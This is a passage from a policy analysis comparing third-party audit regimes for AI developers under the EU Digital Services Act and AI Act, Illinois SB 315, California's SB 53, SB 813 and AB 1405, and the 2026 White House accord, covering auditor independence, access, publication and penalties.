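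### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, gives outside evaluators a firmer role. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines designated by the Commission as having at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Each year, these services must assess the risks they create, including risks to elections, children, health and fundamental rights, and take steps to reduce them.

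Article 37 requires an independent audit at least once a year. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, so these auditors aren't third parties under the strictest definition. But the auditor can't have sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months, can't audit it for more than ten years in a row, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises.

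The auditor gives a verdict of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the verdict is either of the last two, the auditor recommends changes, and the platform has a month to adopt them or explain why it won't. The platform must later publish the audit report, but it can remove confidential information.

An auditor can check fairly easily whether a platform wrote a risk assessment or answered complaints. Judging whether its precautions work is much harder, because the law requires only that they be "reasonable, proportionate and effective". If a company cut its search chatbot's rate of wrong election dates from 5% to 2%, one auditor might praise the improvement, and another might consider 2% unacceptable shortly before a vote. If auditors accept the platform's own targets, a positive verdict shows only that the platform met them.

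X has had to undergo yearly audits since 2023, but Vergnolle noted that its risk reports still left out its chatbot, Grok. A yearly audit is also slow when a company can add or change a chatbot in a day.

### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first AI chatbot to be designated, according to *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*), so the first public audit of ChatGPT may not appear until 2028.

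ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. But many conversations with ChatGPT involve no web search, and it is unclear whether the new duties cover them. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that OpenAI may have to assess the chat function anyway, because the law extends to "related systems". If the Commission disagrees, an auditor could examine how ChatGPT cites news sites but ignore the advice it gives a distressed teenager without searching the web.

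The designation also gives researchers rights to data. Under Article 40, a national regulator can approve, or "vet", researchers who belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and can keep data secure. Vetted researchers can request internal data to study the risks that the law covers and whether the company's precautions are adequate. Other qualifying researchers, including those at nonprofits, can collect public data from the service. AlgorithmWatch is using vetted access to study whether the AI summaries in Google's search results take readers away from news sites.

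Vetted access could also help outsiders study a chatbot's private replies, which they usually can't sample. A researcher might ask OpenAI how often its search answers contained false information about voting, perhaps requesting only totals to keep conversations private. OpenAI could object that the request threatened trade secrets or the security of its service, but it would have to propose another way to provide the data, and the regulator would decide.

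### What a regulator can do with an outside finding

An outside evaluator's finding can be a condition of compliance, evidence in an inquiry, or simply information. The Scientific Panel in this table is a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office.

| Outside finding | Legal role | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly DSA audit | Condition of compliance, and possible evidence | The platform adopts the recommendations or explains its refusal |
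| Vetted researcher's study under the DSA | Information, and possible evidence | Nothing automatic |
| Evaluation before release under the Code | Condition of compliance for signatories, unless an exception applies | The developer considers the result and reports to the AI Office |
| Evaluation by experts appointed under Article 92 | Evidence | The Commission can use it to support an order or a fine |
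| Formal alert from the Scientific Panel | Information | The AI Office can examine the model |
| Whistleblower's report, or a study by METR | Information | The AI Office can ask the company about it |

A platform can't lawfully skip its DSA audit, but a developer can avoid an outside evaluation by refusing to sign the Code or by using one of its exceptions. A bad result in either an audit or an evaluation doesn't automatically stop the company from offering its product. A developer that has signed the Code must not release a model with unacceptable risks, but it decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria it wrote.

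Under Article 92, the Commission chooses the experts, which prevents a company from picking a lenient evaluator. The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic have so far relied on written questions, so the Commission has not yet publicly used this stronger form of outside evaluation.

### How far do the evaluations cover social impacts?

The Safety & Security Chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and accidents; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also tells developers to consider other risks, including discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to the environment and sexual images made without consent. A developer needs to evaluate one of these other risks only if it decides the risk is systemic.

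A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread widely. Hiring bias would often fail the first condition, because small and old models can also favour men. The developer of the chatbot with the 9-point gap could reasonably conclude that the risk wasn't systemic, and then no outsider would have to test for it.

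The European Commission seems to read the rules more broadly than the chapter's lead drafters do. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists "threats to fundamental rights" alongside the four compulsory risks, but the drafters wanted the Commission to apply the duties only to risks specific to frontier AI. If it follows their advice, most fundamental rights problems will fall outside these evaluations.

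Persuasion is more likely to be evaluated, because harmful manipulation is on the compulsory list. But a small open model like the one Hackenburg and colleagues made more persuasive would probably fall below the computing threshold, so its developer would have no systemic-risk duties.

The chapter's examples of risk do not include financial costs or the conditions of data workers, two of the categories that Reuel and colleagues surveyed. Energy use comes under a different part of the AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to record their known or estimated consumption and give it to the AI Office on request. They don't have to publish it, so the gap in public reporting on environmental impact may continue.

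Other rules cover some social harms without any systemic-risk evaluation. Since 2 December 2026, the amended AI Act has banned AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent. The Digital Services Act covers risks to fundamental rights even when they aren't specific to advanced models, so an auditor could examine discrimination in ChatGPT's search answers. That audit wouldn't cover the hiring chatbot either, because it is neither a search engine nor a platform with 45 million users.

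## Audits in American state law and the White House accord

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law is mandatory, unlike the European Union's code of practice, which developers can decline to sign. California has begun to regulate auditors but doesn't require any developer to hire one. Six companies have promised the White House that they will each hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026.

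### Which developers Illinois covers

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) had support from both parties. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

The audit duty applies to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold. The count includes any later fine-tuning. The company and its affiliates must also have earned more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

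The revenue condition spares small companies the cost of an audit, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a company's models are. A well-funded start-up could train a very large model before it had much revenue. It would still have to publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, but it would not have to have an auditor check its work.

### What the auditor checks

Each large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, uses outside assessors, protects its model weights and manages the models its own staff use. The developer must review the framework at least once a year.

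From 2028, the company must also hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the section of the Act that contains these duties. The audit therefore covers the framework and the risk summaries the company publishes with each new model, but not duties in other sections, such as reporting a serious incident within 72 hours or protecting whistleblowers.

The developer writes most of the standard that the auditor applies. Suppose a company's framework forbids the release of any model that can answer more than 20% of a set of hard questions about biological weapons, and a new model answers 22%. If the company releases the model anyway, the auditor must report the breach. But if the company first raises its limit to 25%, and publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days, the release complies with the new framework and the auditor has no breach to report, although outsiders can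 see that the limit changed.

The audit has more substance because the same section of the Act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a company made reasonably and in good faith. If a company announced that its safeguards blocked nearly all requests for help with weapons, an auditor would have reason to ask for the test results behind the claim.

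The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which AI auditing still largely lacks. The auditor must also report whether the company has "substantially complied". The Act doesn't define that phrase, so two competent auditors could disagree about whether a company that completed a risk assessment late had substantially complied.

### Independence, access and publication

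The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but the fee can't depend on the result. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor needs proven competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety.

These rules are looser than those Brundage and colleagues proposed. The Act doesn't limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client, or require a waiting period for people who move between auditor and client. It also doesn't expressly stop a firm from auditing controls it helped design. The auditor must, however, disclose any conflicts of interest in its report.

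The developer must give the auditor all "materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the Act requires it to publish. To protect its secrets, the developer can make the auditor work on its premises and restrict copying or note-taking. The Act doesn't mention access to the models, so an auditor who wanted to repeat a safety test, instead of reading the company's account of it, would have to argue that access was reasonably necessary.

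The finished report must describe any material breaches and the reasons for them, assess the company's internal controls in detail, and explain the auditor's methods. It must also list the people who worked on the audit, and the lead auditor must sign it. What follows is mostly up to the developer:

1. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy on its website.
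2. It may remove whatever it needs to in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws.
3. It describes what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret.
4. It sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.
5. It keeps the full report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years.

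Surprisingly, step 4 entitles the officials who enforce the law only to a redacted report. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, receives developers' own safety reports almost unredacted. The Illinois Act's drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some full audit reports, because the Act exempts any that officials hold from public records requests, but it gives officials no express right to demand one.

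AI companies had some influence on these terms. Illinois lawmakers amended the bill after hearing concerns from Anthropic, Republican senators, a group called Secure AI and the state's emergency agency, according to the radio station Rewind 93.5. The amendments clarified auditors' qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of company secrets, and moved a start date from 2027 to 2028.

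### Dates and penalties in Illinois

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | The Act takes effect. Large developers must file a yearly disclosure statement and share the cost of administering the Act. |
| 1 January 2028 | Large developers must have a framework, and the yearly audit duty starts. |
| 1 January 2029 | The state's first yearly report on safety incidents is due. |

A company that later becomes a large developer has 90 days before its audit duty starts. For example, if its revenue first passes $500 million in 2028, the duty would begin around 1 April 2029. The Act requires a yearly audit but sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the public may not see the first reports until late 2028 or 2029.

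Only the Attorney General can bring a case. A company that skips the audit, fails to publish the report or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Three million dollars is 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company the law covers, and a far smaller share for a company like Google. By comparison, the maximum European fine is at least 3% of revenue.

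The Illinois Act gives an unfavorable audit legal consequences, unlike New York City's law, which sets no passing standard. An Illinois auditor who reports that a developer did not follow its own framework gives the Attorney General evidence of a violation. This makes the audit more useful, but it also gives the developer a stronger reason to look for a lenient auditor, which the Act allows.

### California: disclosure first, auditors later

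California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53, passed in 2025 and was a model for the Illinois Act. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, and it provides for reports to the state on serious incidents and on the risks of models used internally. These reports are exempt from public records requests, and the Attorney General can seek penalties for non-compliance. Illinois's compulsory audit is among the main differences between the two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

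SB 53 therefore relies on disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning. Lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act early or leave people unprotected if they wait. Under SB 53, companies, which hold most of the expertise, design their own precautions and publish evidence about them. Government bodies then check the companies' claims, and later laws can draw on the findings.

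Checking is the weaker half of this plan, because a state official who receives a company's summary of its own risk assessment has little to compare it with. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and assessing companies, and they want the state to receive enough information about serious incidents. Their report discloses that one of its writers has since moved to Anthropic, another to the California office that receives SB 53's incident reports, and one of its advisers to OpenAI.

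On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that could help build a system for third-party AI audits, as CIO Dive reported. SB 813 deals with how the state recognises expert auditors, and AB 1405 sets up a public register of auditors. Neither bill requires developers to have an audit.

**SB 813** gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for "independent verification organisations", which are AI auditors whose expertise in assessing risk the state has recognised. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, sound methods and independence from the companies it assesses. It must also consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts.

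An organisation can accept market-rate fees from the companies it assesses, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. California's wording on independence resembles the European code's but doesn't rule out financial dependence. An auditor that earned most of its income from one developer might therefore qualify in California but not under the European code, although the agency must still consider whether money affects the auditor's judgement.

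The final law is much more modest than earlier versions. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed a version that would have created a state commission and two sets of standards, one for testing whether an AI system met the law and one for testing whether it went well beyond it. Legislators dropped the commission and the two-level scheme, so the law creates no official way for a company to show that it does more than the minimum.

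**AB 1405** requires the same agency to open its register by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigned for these laws, describes this in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* as a ban on unregistered AI audits in general. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) is narrower, covering only audits that are done on behalf of someone else and that assess the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A university researcher who tests a chatbot for bias on her own initiative would not have to register.

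To register, auditors must describe their services, the standards they use and the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate. Registered auditors must also follow rules that are stricter than those in Illinois in several respects:

- They can't audit a system or control that they helped to design or operate.
- They can't assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the client in a role closely connected with the subject of the audit.
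- Nobody on the audit team can seek or discuss a job with the client during the audit.
- The report must list each deficiency and any gaps in the auditor's access or evidence.

The third rule would forbid employment discussions like those a METR team member had with Anthropic during METR's assessment. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from working for a client for a year after the audit, but the final law allows them to accept a job with the client the day after finishing.

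Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards are deemed to meet the independence and reporting rules. This avoids duplication, but those standards cover independence and evidence in general, and an accountant who follows them may know little about how language models fail. The client doesn't have to publish the audit report. An auditor who breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the agency can refer the case to the Attorney General.

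According to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing, the California Chamber of Commerce opposed a draft of AB 1405 as "premature" because the field lacked objective standards for judging auditors. The agency must publish its criteria under SB 813 a year before registration becomes compulsory, which partly addresses this objection. But an auditor can register without meeting those criteria, so customers might mistake a registration number for proof of quality. To prevent this, AB 1405 requires the register to carry a notice that the state doesn't endorse the auditors on it.

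Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license AI auditors, and the Transparency Coalition expects lawmakers to consider a bill in early 2027.

### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies announced the accord on 29 September 2026. The six signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It has four parts:

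1. **Controls:** technical safeguards on the company's most advanced models.
2. **Internal monitoring:** a team inside the company that watches for safety problems.
3. **Independent audit:** outside auditors or evaluators who assess whether the controls work.
4. **Board oversight:** an independent committee of the company's board that reviews the findings and the company's response.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* calls the accord "morally binding," but courts cannot enforce a moral obligation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

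The accord originally had no deadlines. The White House published some on 3 December, after the companies met its AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
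| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board meet and check compliance |

Each company has to hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, so the auditor could sign a contract without knowing which standards it will audit against. Starting early could help if the auditor warns the company that a proposed standard is too vague to test. But an auditor that helps write the controls would later be checking its own work, which California will forbid in the audits its law covers.

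Stan also points out that the companies have set no date by which the auditors must finish, and the list of deadlines includes no date for publishing the findings. A company could therefore meet its December deadline by signing a contract, and the public might never learn the result. Anthropic, which has already let METR's evaluators work inside the company, may not need to change much to comply.

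In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026), chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, argues that the accord also leaves undefined who is qualified to audit, what independence requires and how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, published methods and independent checks on auditors' work.

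Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it would probably gain business from such requirements. Her criticism is still sound, because anyone can compare it with the published commitments. Her remedies deserve more caution, because an accreditation scheme could exclude incompetent auditors but could also favour established assurance firms over small research groups that know more about how models behave.

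On paper, the accord sets auditors a harder task than the Illinois Act does, because they are supposed to assess whether the safeguards work, while an Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a company followed its own rules. But the Illinois auditor has a legal right to documents and must produce a report that the company has to publish, at least in part.

### A proposed federal duty

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan federal bill, would require the largest AI companies to submit their language models to independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill was still before Congress in mid-September 2026.

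Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, endorsed the audit proposal at a meeting with lawmakers that month. OpenAI had supported state AI laws before, but this was the first time it had backed a federal requirement for outsiders to assess developers' work. The company supports only parts of the bill, so its endorsement doesn't commit it to particular rules on access or publication, which will largely determine how demanding the audits are.

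The White House was also considering whether to give its accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If the accord gained legal force, officials would have to settle questions about standards and auditors that the companies can now settle themselves.

### How the adopted measures compare

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 53 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | White House accord |
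|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and revenue above $500 million | Developing a frontier model, with extra duties for large developers | Conducting an audit of controls needed to comply with state law | Signing |
| Auditor | Chosen by the developer, with no financial interest in it | None required | Registered from 2029; can also apply for state recognition | Chosen by the company |
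| Access | All materials "reasonably necessary" | No auditor to give access to | No right of access, but the auditor must report gaps | Not covered by the deadlines |
| Standard | The Act's duties and the developer's own framework | The developer's own framework | "Widely recognized industry standards", where they exist | The company's internal standards |
| Publication | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Framework published by the developer; incident reports confidential | Report goes to the client | Not covered by the deadlines |
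| Sanction | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | Civil penalty | Removal from the register, and possible referral to the Attorney General | None |

The developer's own rules are the main standard under Illinois law, SB 53 and the accord. California's laws on auditors could eventually provide a more independent standard, because the state agency has to identify existing standards with help from outside experts. An Illinois auditor looking for "generally accepted" standards might then cite California's choices.

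### Could an audit protect the company more than the public?

By August 2026, state and federal proposals had started a debate about how to hold AI companies accountable (Whitford, 2026, *Auditing pitch sparks US debate about how to hold AI companies accountable*). The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) supports outside assessment only if it meets eight conditions. It warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is New York City's law on hiring tools, which was apparently too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

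An audit could help a company defend itself in court. Suppose a chatbot tells a patient in California to take the wrong dose, and he is injured and sues. The company replies that a state-recognised organisation audited its medical safeguards. If the law treated the audit as proof that the company had been careful, the patient would lose even if the auditor had never tested questions about his medicine. The company would then have a strong reason to look for the easiest audit that qualified.

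SB 813 avoids this outcome because its final text makes an audit that follows a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. The company can present the audit as evidence of care, and the patient's lawyer can point out what the auditor left out, though a weak audit could still sway a jury.

The dispute over SB 813 began before legislators settled on that wording. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the 2025 version records opposition from the Chamber of Commerce and from the Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent people who sue companies. It also notes that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the bodies the state would authorise. As with Schellman, Fathom's interest in the result doesn't make its arguments wrong.

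Audits can also create legal risks for a company. Under AB 1405 the auditor must list every deficiency it finds, and a company that ignored one would struggle to justify that to a jury. This risk should encourage companies to fix the problems, but where audits are voluntary, as they are for developers in California, it also gives a cautious company a reason not to commission one. Employers in New York City responded to a similar risk by paying for audits and refusing to publish them.

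The Illinois Act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations, but it leaves their rights under other laws unchanged. It has no provision making a good audit a defence.

### One audit or several?

A developer that operates nationally has to follow each state's rules, which are similar so far but could come to conflict. The law firm Skadden notes that the Illinois Act generally follows the California and New York laws. Davis Wright Tremaine, another law firm, finds that the three laws share most of their definitions and thresholds, and sees a common model emerging. A developer could probably use much the same framework in all three states, but Illinois also requires an audit, and Virginia may add its own licensing rules for auditors.

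To avoid duplication, the Illinois Act lets a developer comply with certain federal laws, regulations or guidance instead of the state's requirements. The state's emergency agency must name those that qualify, and they must require incident reporting and independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that chooses this route and breaks the federal rules also violates Illinois law.

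Depending on its final text, the FRONTIER Act might meet these conditions, and one federal audit could then satisfy Illinois as well. That may be part of the act's appeal to a company like OpenAI. The White House accord almost certainly doesn't meet them, because it has no binding requirements. A company that hires an auditor in December to follow the accord could still reuse much of the work in Illinois, if the auditor met the state's rules and examined the duties that Illinois requires an audit to cover.

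California similarly tried to reduce duplication with SB 813, which directs the agency to accept audits prepared for other purposes where practicable, as long as they meet its requirements. These provisions could spare developers some repeated audits, but developers would still have to pay lawyers to work out which audits count.

### Which measures reach social impacts?

The Illinois audit covers only catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

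Many serious harms fall outside this definition. If a chatbot recommended dangerous doses to 60 people in separate conversations, the injuries would not come from a single incident, and bad medical advice isn't one of the three kinds of conduct. Neither Grok's millions of sexualised images nor the 9-point gap in the hypothetical hiring chatbot would count. A company could mention such problems in its framework, but the Act doesn't require it to.

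The accord is less precise. Since each signatory writes its own minimum standards, a company could include bias or privacy, but none of the published deadlines requires this. SB 53, like the Illinois law it inspired, is mainly about catastrophic risk.

California's rules for auditors have the widest reach, because AB 1405 and SB 813 cover any AI system and any state law. They could apply to an audit of a hiring tool's safeguards against discrimination, if the employer needed those safeguards to comply with California law. The auditor would then have to register, avoid reviewing its own work and report the limits of its evidence.

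Separate rules in California already encourage such audits. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Job Bias Rules Carry ‘Backdoor’ Mandate for Audits* explains that when someone accuses an employer of discrimination, whether the employer tested for bias can count as evidence. One employment lawyer called this "kind of a backdoor way of mandating a bias audit". California's approach avoids the main weakness of New York City's law, which lets an employer escape the audit requirement by deciding that its software plays only a small part in its decisions. But the evidence matters mainly once someone complains, and an applicant who doesn't know why a chatbot ranked her low may never complain.

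Illinois cities could go further, although the Act limits their power to regulate AI. The enacted text reserves only the regulation of frontier models to the state, though Davis Wright Tremaine describes it as reserving AI regulation more broadly. Chicago might therefore still be able to require bias audits of hiring software, as New York City does. A vendor whose software runs on a frontier model could argue that the Act protects it from such a rule, and a court would have to decide.
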